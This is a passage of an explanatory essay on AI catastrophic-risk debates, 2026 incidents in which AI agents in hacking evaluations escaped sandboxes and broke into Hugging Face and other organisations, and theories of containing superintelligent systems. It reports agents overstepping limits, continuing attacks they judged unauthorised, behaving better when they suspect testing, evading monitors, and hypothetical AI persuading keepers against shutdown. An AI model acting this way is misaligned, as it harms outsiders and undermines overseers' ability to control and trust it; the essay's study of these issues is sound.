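In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Because a survey can reach people who don't give interviews or sign open letters, this result makes it harder to dismiss the worry as limited to a few famous people. But a researcher could favour slowing or stopping development because of job losses or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

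In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents to one question gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%.

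That cannot be right, because an outcome with one particular cause is never more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Naming the cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The respondents were AI experts, but a change of wording doubled their estimate. Also, 85% of those invited did not reply, and worried experts may have been more likely to take part.

A more recent survey of 272 experts, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they were. The experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information, the risk they rated least likely to cause such harm. They almost certainly did not have extinction in mind when they answered about false information, so their higher figures do not support Hubinger's.

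Trained forecasters were much less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and had them debate for months. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the specialists.

But skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI. The superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but not that either underestimated the chance of extinction. Both groups gave their answers before ChatGPT came out.

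### Who gains from being believed

Huang told CBS that people who talk of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he did not know what they were. He suspects that AI companies want to escape laws that already apply to them. One part of Amodei's plan for slowing development fits that suspicion, because it would need waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. But Amodei has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams, which would be odd for a company trying to avoid scrutiny.

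A more common charge is that the warnings work as advertising, because people will assume that a product that might end the world is powerful. Anthropic made this charge easier to believe by issuing its warnings in the same autumn that it sold shares to the public. Kennedy found that Hinton was pleased the company was warning people at all.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, shortly before the share sale, insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. If so, insiders are more worried than their public warnings suggest. This is one person's account of conversations that others cannot check, but Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

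People who play down the danger have interests too. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by selling the chips that AI runs on, so slower development would probably reduce its sales. LeCun founded AMI Labs to pursue a different kind of AI, and the company benefits if investors conclude that today's language models are a dead end.

Attachment to one's work can also distort judgement, as money can. In an open letter to AI researchers published on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio describes his own "motivated reasoning". For years he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find a fix in time. He could no longer believe this once ChatGPT appeared, and he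 now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

The letter is a rare first-hand account of how an expert can dismiss a risk without being paid to. It also gives a reason to discount the optimism of people who love building AI, though Bengio cannot know that LeCun or Jordan reasons as he did. Bengio also has a stake of his own. He asks researchers to consider leaving the frontier companies, and says that groups like LawZero, his nonprofit, need people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

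Everyone in this argument has a stake in it, so the most trustworthy evidence is the kind that embarrasses its publisher. For example, Google gained nothing obvious by disclosing the training accident that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

### Acting without an agreed probability

Bengio's letter says that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything, including some ways of slowing AI down, since those carry risks too. A more workable rule is to weigh a precaution's drawbacks against the loss it can be expected to prevent.

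Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *C* the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking when *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss would be 1,000 times the cost and that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The measure is then worth taking for anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 1%. Hinton would accept it, but the median superforecaster would not. If the measure removed half of the risk, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and both would accept it.

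People who will never agree on *p* can still agree on a precaution if it is cheap and effective enough. Even LeCun's comparison is consistent with this, since governments go to great lengths to prevent nuclear war. But a measure that removes none of the risk isn't justified even if Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is right. If a measure holds back careful developers while reckless ones overtake them, it increases the risk (*r* is negative), and the people most afraid of AI have the most reason to oppose it.

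## Cutting models off from outside systems

Disconnecting a dangerous model from the internet seems like a precaution people could accept however likely they think extinction is. OpenAI and Anthropic believed they were already doing this in their riskiest tests, but in July 2026 both discovered that their models had got out and broken into other organisations' systems.

### The 2026 incidents

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers gave a model a hacking task on a simulated network to learn what it could do if misused. The usual task is to find a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off some of the safeguards used in released versions.

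Before the evaluation that made the news, OpenAI agents in training began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had not enabled messaging or internet access for many of the training tasks involved. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much it mattered, and testing resumed.

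By 8 July agents had got out again. Over the next few days they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

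Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

That admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three models had broken into three organisations. By 9 September, when Anthropic published a fuller assessment, it had found a fourth case, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

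| Claude model | Who was affected | Damage | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside parties | Unauthorised access | Broke in after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Copied credentials and user data, deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package | Used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Suspected that the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
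| Internal research model | One unrelated company | Broke into an online application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its models to the internet on purpose. Christiano's example of the agent that invented a second user to support its malicious code came from this test. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, but it says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

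Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies too, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

The damage was small compared with the takeover Christiano describes. But by the time Anthropic disclosed the incident, it had managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

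### What the scientists asked for

On 13 October, 420 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). One of them, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that they drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security. It makes three recommendations:

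1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models able to hack should adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping" them.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise good practice, both in alignment and in forms of containment that allow more access than an air gap does.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

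The first two recommendations are based on the idea that the less predictable a model is, the less it should be allowed to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent tries something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, and that a company gives its agents 50,000 tasks a day. The company should then expect about five harmful attempts a day. If the agents work on machines cut off from outside systems, those attempts ruin some work. If the agents can send email, some of the attempts reach strangers. If they can change the software on a hospital's servers, even one attempt may do unacceptable harm.

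The company can restore the balance by permitting less or by making the agents more predictable, as alignment research tries to do. An air gap permits so little that the company hardly needs to predict anything. With each permission the company adds, it needs better evidence about how the model behaves. The letter's signatories admit that nobody yet knows how to strike this balance, and they give no measure of predictability. Until someone finds one, a standards body would have to rely largely on judgement.

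Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. The letter, which Reuters reports has signatories from 34 countries, proposes a body that would set standards and keep records. Organisations would have to report their failures, but the letter does not specify who would compel them and proposes no penalties.

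Even so, the summer's events are a good reason to make reporting compulsory. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after a competitor had admitted to one, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case. OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the first warning signs had appeared in May. A useful reporting rule would have to set how far back an investigation goes rather than leave that to the company under investigation.

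### Weak sandboxes or bad training

LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has "zero concerns" about the incidents and calls them "totally preventable", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Dong Jing reported that Aidan Gomez also blames the sandboxes. Bengio mainly blames training, which he thinks rewards agents for reaching a goal by whatever means work. The letter, which Bengio signed, attributes the incidents to both training and sandboxes, and calls for better alignment and stronger sandboxes.

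These readings conflict less than they seem to, because LeCun and Gomez are mainly explaining why nothing stopped the agents, while Bengio is explaining why the agents tried. An incident requires both an attempt and a failure to block it. Anthropic accepts that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but it still treats its models' behaviour as misaligned. AISI (2026) likewise investigated the model's alignment while insisting that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

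LeCun's claim that the agents only did as they were told is disputed. One version of the claim is that the agents, which were in a hacking exercise, mistook everything they encountered for part of it and would have stopped had they known better. Anthropic held roughly this view in July, when it called its first three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by restarting the July run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue,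 using a simulator in place of the outside world so that nobody could be hurt.

The additions did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every run the researchers observed. But once about four were in place, the model said more often than not, when they stopped and asked it directly, that attacking would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would do harm.

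An honest mistake should disappear once someone corrects it, so this version of the sandbox reading doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic has also abandoned it. In Anthropic's reruns, clearer signs of a real target made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue. It also thinks the research model that stopped by itself may have done so by luck, because that model continued its attack in most reruns.

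LeCun could fall back on the narrower claim that the agents followed their orders and nobody had ordered them to leave outsiders alone. This claim has more support. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary with an explicit order not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such an order in their own instructions, where it might work even better. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

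But three attacks in 25 runs is a lot for an agent that has been told not to attack. The narrower claim also fits the Hugging Face case poorly. One agent there noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and continued because it wanted the solution. Most of the agents already had the flag by then. They kept going because they had misunderstood how the test would be marked, and the extra break-ins did not raise their scores. A few others looked at what the group was doing and refused to join.

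Other evidence on Bengio's side comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who gave eight models the same opportunity to deliver malicious code to an outsider during 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
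| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Weaknesses in the sandbox cannot explain differences this large, because every model ran in the same kind of sandbox. Capability alone doesn't seem to explain them either. In separate work on cheating, AISI found no clear relationship across developers between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and concluded that training techniques matter a great deal.

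The zeros need careful interpretation, though. When GPT-5.5 held back, it usually cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their better behavior may last only while they think they are being watched.

How training produces the behaviour is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents increasingly probing the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, and that the training then reinforced the habit. This is close to what Bengio's account predicts. Anthropic looked for a similar pattern, but the biased reasoning that appeared in its training runs did not become more common as they went on. Adding more alignment training did reduce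 it. So training can apparently weaken the behaviour even where rewards did not obviously teach it.

A cleaner test would change only the training. Developers could take the copies of a model they save during training, put each one in the same simulated sandbox with the same flaws and instructions, and count its attacks. If later copies attacked more often than earlier ones that were equally able to attack, Bengio's explanation would look right. If the earliest copies attacked just as often, the rewards would not be the cause, and better sandboxes and clearer instructions would deserve more of the effort.

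AISI cannot do this alone because it lacks the companies' training data. The copies would also have to mistake the simulation for reality, which is getting harder to achieve. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their replay of the July incident.

If LeCun is right, a company that fixes its test environments has dealt with most of the problem, but if Bengio is right, the air gap protects outsiders only until the company releases the model and connects it to their systems.

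### What isolation costs

Agents are useful because they are connected to outside systems. An air-gapped model can still prove theorems or review a program copied onto its machine, but it cannot book a flight, answer a customer or repair a website that has gone down. The letter's first recommendation covers organisations that deploy or test models capable of hacking, and the models best at hacking are now general-purpose ones that companies sell to the public. Taken literally, the recommendation would disconnect products that many people already use for work. The signatories seem to recognise this, because they call the air gap an initial default and want the international body to find something less drastic.

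Isolating models would also limit defenders. After the July incident, OpenAI argued that models which are good at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which was hacked, went further in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A sealed model could search copied code for flaws, but it could not watch a live network and respond to an attack. If only careful companies sealed their models, attackers would still have connected models that defenders lacked.

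Isolation also makes safety testing less reliable. AISI used to give models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and because the agents needed to download tools. A sealed test may underestimate what a model could do after release. Testers also have to simulate whatever they leave out, and a model that detects the simulation may behave differently.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access to outside systems is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI decided that the realism this access provided was no longer worth the risk. Testers must now justify each connection, and AISI is building finer controls that allow only the connections a test needs. This approach preserves more realism than a complete air gap, but someone must decide correctly in advance which connections are harmless.

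### OpenAI's new barriers

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July and thought it would hold. In its August measures, the company assumes that any single barrier may fail. It said it was moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and arranging its network so that compromising one program would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had covered many training runs but not the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. The company said the work had taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

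OpenAI went further in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now runs frontier training without live internet access, uses its strongest models to continually test the containment, and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Removing live internet access comes close to the letter's default, though only for training.

The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In July OpenAI's staff learned too late that the agents needed stopping, the problem Wiener had foreseen. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access across several groups of servers by the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to them did not come until 19 July, so a faster switch would have saved less than a minute out of eight days.

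Better monitoring would have helped much more. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took about a day to spread through Hugging Face, though software can do a lot in half an hour. It is harder to say whether the monitor will do as well in the next incident, because OpenAI has judged it on one that its staff had already studied closely. When Anthropic ran a similar check on its own cases, its new monitors of written reasoning missed the one involving Mythos 5.

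### The December network test

LeCun's complaint about horribly designed sandboxes suggests that well-designed ones would hold. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a related test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. Earlier test networks of this kind usually contained a deliberate way in for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed.

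GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the test network in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI said it had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

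The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A customer using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra against a company with an alert security team would face obstacles that were absent from the test.

The lack of a security team matters most for containment, because Zero Energy tested defenses that nobody was monitoring, whereas a developer can watch its sandbox and shut down whatever is inside. The safeguards matter less, because developers switch them off in their own hacking evaluations, which is where the July break-ins began. The models were also breaking into a network rather than out of one, but both depend on finding flaws that competent designers overlooked. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a carefully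 built sandbox that is still connected to the outside. It is much weaker evidence against an air gap, which leaves no connection to attack.

It also shows how quickly a test of a barrier goes out of date. AISI reported in an accompanying post that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, never got through Zero Energy. A developer who had tested only that model would have concluded that the network was secure, and the two Astra models came out within months.

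## Whether a system smarter than people can be contained at all

An air gap leaves no network connection to attack, but people still have to read what the model writes for it to be useful. Hinton thinks a system much smarter than those people could escape by influencing them.

### Persuading the keepers

At the MIT conference in May 2023, Hinton said that AI systems could learn manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him as saying that even if such systems cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". According to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, he has since said that he expects AI to persuade whoever is about to turn it off not to do so. ABC 17 News reported that he compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy.

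He also said, in the Guardian interview that Constantin covered, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." A confined system may get many chances to escape, and its keepers have to resist every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking its way out in any one conversation. Over 1,000 independent conversations, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The keepers can lower that chance if they recognise a failed attempt and shut the system down, so the danger is greatest when an attempt looks like ordinary good advice.

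The argument that a system smarter than people cannot be contained depends on the system's surroundings as well as its intelligence. The system has to be able to communicate with someone who can release it or do something harmful on its behalf. A chess grandmaster nearly always beats a novice, but not when the grandmaster starts with only a king. If releasing the system takes three people and only one of them sees what it writes, persuading that person is not enough unless they can persuade the other two.

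The evidence on persuasion is thin. Hinton said in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), that language models were already very good at persuading people to do things. But in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the maintainer still refused an agent's code after the agent invented a second user. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded people to let him out, though they had expected to refuse. He did not publish the conversations. Their outcomes suggest that firm intentions are not a reliable barrier, even against another human, but give little indication of how much more persuasive a machine would be.

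Keepers can also limit what the system may say. Asking it nothing would protect them from persuasion, but then they would get no use from it. Roman Yampolskiy once suggested allowing it to answer only yes or no. That makes persuasion much harder, but 20 such answers can still convey any of about a million messages, and a false "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe could kill people.

### The proof from the halting problem

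In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. They imagine a keeper that checks whether each program would harm people before letting it run, and blocks only the harmful ones. They prove that no computer program can do this correctly in every case.

Their proof relies on Turing's work on the halting problem. The problem is to find a single procedure that can correctly determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input, meaning that it eventually finishes rather than running forever.

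Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If it would, the contrary program runs forever, and if it wouldn't, the contrary program halts. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no procedure can answer every case of it.

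Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is undecidable too. They write *R* for a program and *D* for its input, which in the case of a superintelligent machine is the state of the world. *Harm(R, D)* is the imagined test, which returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" if it would not. *Control(R, D)* is the keeper, which blocks the program when *Harm* returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. The proof is a reduction, meaning that it shows how anyone who had *Harm* could use it to solve the halting problem:

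1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation from the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and then runs *HarmHumans*, a routine that certainly harms people and then finishes.
3. If *T* halts, *HaltHarm* goes on to the harmful routine. If *T* runs forever, *HaltHarm* never reaches it. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people if, and only if, *T* halts on *I*.
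4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*, without running it. "True" means that *T* halts, and "false" means that it does not.
5. Because *T* and *I* could be anything, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so *Harm* cannot exist, and neither can a *Control* that is always right.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program supplied to it as data. They also assume that the world may supply any program. Predicting what the machine will do is then as hard as predicting what every possible program will do.

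### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is valid but has little to do with intelligence, since an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and still trust their phones, but they doubt that people could rely on a superintelligence in the same way. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what such a system might be able to do, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

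*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, explains the theorem's main limit. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for *every* program, but engineers need to know about the particular program they are working with. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

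A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as a machine of its size can, and then halts. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the article appeared, mathematicians had not settled even the case of machines with five internal states, because they could not prove that about 40 of them never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case with a computer-checked proof. The five-state busy beaver halts after 47,176,870 steps, though the cases of larger machines may never be settled.

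A keeper can also be safe without being right about every program. The theorem rules out *Control*, which would have to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A keeper could instead allow a program only if it has a proof that the program is harmless. It would let *HaltHarm* run if someone had proved that *T* never halts, and refuse it otherwise. Alfonseca and colleagues say that some small rate of error remains even in the best case, but this keeper's errors would all be refusals of harmless programs.

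Such a keeper is useful only if enough valuable programs come with proofs. One that refused every program would be safe but useless. CSER suggests building AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work, which would make the AI easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They don't prove this, and it may well be wrong for some of these tasks. For example, an AI could use unrestricted reasoning to design a vaccine, while the machine that makes the vaccine runs only a small program that people have checked.

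### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to base containment on mathematical proof. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who was among the first to argue that AI systems would seek resources and self-preservation. Their approach relies on the fact that finding a proof can be extremely hard while checking one is easy. A proof written in a formal language is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program of a few hundred lines can check every step, and no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of something false.

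People therefore don't have to trust the AI that writes the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the same point about today's language models, since the checker rejects any nonsense they invent and they have to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro build on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it satisfies a stated requirement, and the machine checks the proof before running the program.

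An untrusted AI might write the control program for a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller. The doctors require that the pump never deliver more than 10 units in any hour. The program keeps a running total of the doses from the past hour and gives another dose only if the new total would be 10 units or less.

The total starts at zero. If a new dose passes the test, the total afterwards is at most 10, and if it fails, the pump does not give it and the total stays the same. Old doses drop out over time, which can only lower the total. The total therefore never exceeds 10.

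The pump checks this proof and runs the program. If the AI had left out the test and the program could exceed the limit, no valid proof would exist and the pump would not run it. The proof holds no matter how the program chooses the size of each dose. Even a neural network that nobody understands could choose it, as long as every dose has to pass the test.

A checker of this kind also replaces one of the people whom Hinton expects a clever system to persuade, and it cannot be flattered, bribed or frightened. Tegmark and Omohundro want to put such checks in many places. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each work only with a proof of safety, and the chips running the AI would run only certified programs. A system could escape these checks only if people gave it machines without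 them, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard for powerful hardware.

People would still have to maintain the checks properly. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite a report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

They also expect that most programs carrying proofs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover how to do a task and then turn its method into ordinary code. This is plausible for a pump but much less so for a general assistant, because nobody knows whether ordinary code could reproduce everything a large network does.

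### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

The pump's proof concerns only what the pump does. The doctors want the patient to stay alive, and to prove anything about that, someone has to describe what the drug does to a body. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a fuller guarantee would need. The article has 17 authors, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, and proposes three components:

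- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the pump, it would include how quickly patients' bodies remove the drug, with a range to allow for differences between patients.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, such as keeping the amount of drug in the blood below a dangerous level.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may prove that this always happens, or prove that the probability of failure is below some limit.

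The verifier would have to consider every removal rate in the range, including those of patients the designers had never met. Testing cannot do this, because it covers only the cases testers try. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade.

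A proof has another advantage over a test when the system can tell that people are testing it. A proof that covers every input includes the inputs that would make the system behave differently outside the laboratory, so it gives the same assurance whether or not the system believes anyone is watching. Bengio later proposed a guardrail, a separate check that blocks risky actions. It is less strict because it relies on an estimate of harm instead of a proof.

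Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for the chance that the world model is wrong. By their formula, if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe is at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, though the system may be safer in practice. Even a flawless proof can therefore offer only a weak guarantee if the system runs for long enough, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate *ε* for situations that have never occurred.

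### What a proof can miss

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware they run on. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, the attacker reads the same row of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the data in a neighbouring row. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs down to the chips and adding sensors that detect tampering. That would block known attacks of this kind, but the proof would then depend on a model of the chip, and a factory might not build the chip exactly as designed.

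Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. But they reject the objection that the world is too complicated to model, arguing that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible.

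That conclusion does not follow. An accurate model might exist only inside the AI's own weights, where people could not read or check it. An attacker also needs to predict only one route to success, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. At a conference in August 2026, Hinton similarly said of cyberattacks that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", according to Egan in *Godfather of AI*.

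Defining harm is even harder than modeling the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. If they choose something easier to measure, a capable system may satisfy the measure and still do harm.

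Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of what the system should do. They are partly right, but a person watching a system, unlike a proof checker, can recognise a harm that nobody defined beforehand. They also recommend starting with narrow requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. That would stop anyone from ordering smallpox, but it would not stop a system that designed a new pathogen missing from the list.

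Conversation is the hardest case because proving that an answer is safe requires a model of how readers will respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human reactions and requiring safety under each of them. But if the set includes a reader who does whatever the AI suggests, hardly any useful answer will pass, and if it leaves that reader out, the proof doesn't cover the person Hinton is worried about. Proofs therefore work much better for containing a system that controls a pump than for containing one that gives advice.

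### The 123 software libraries

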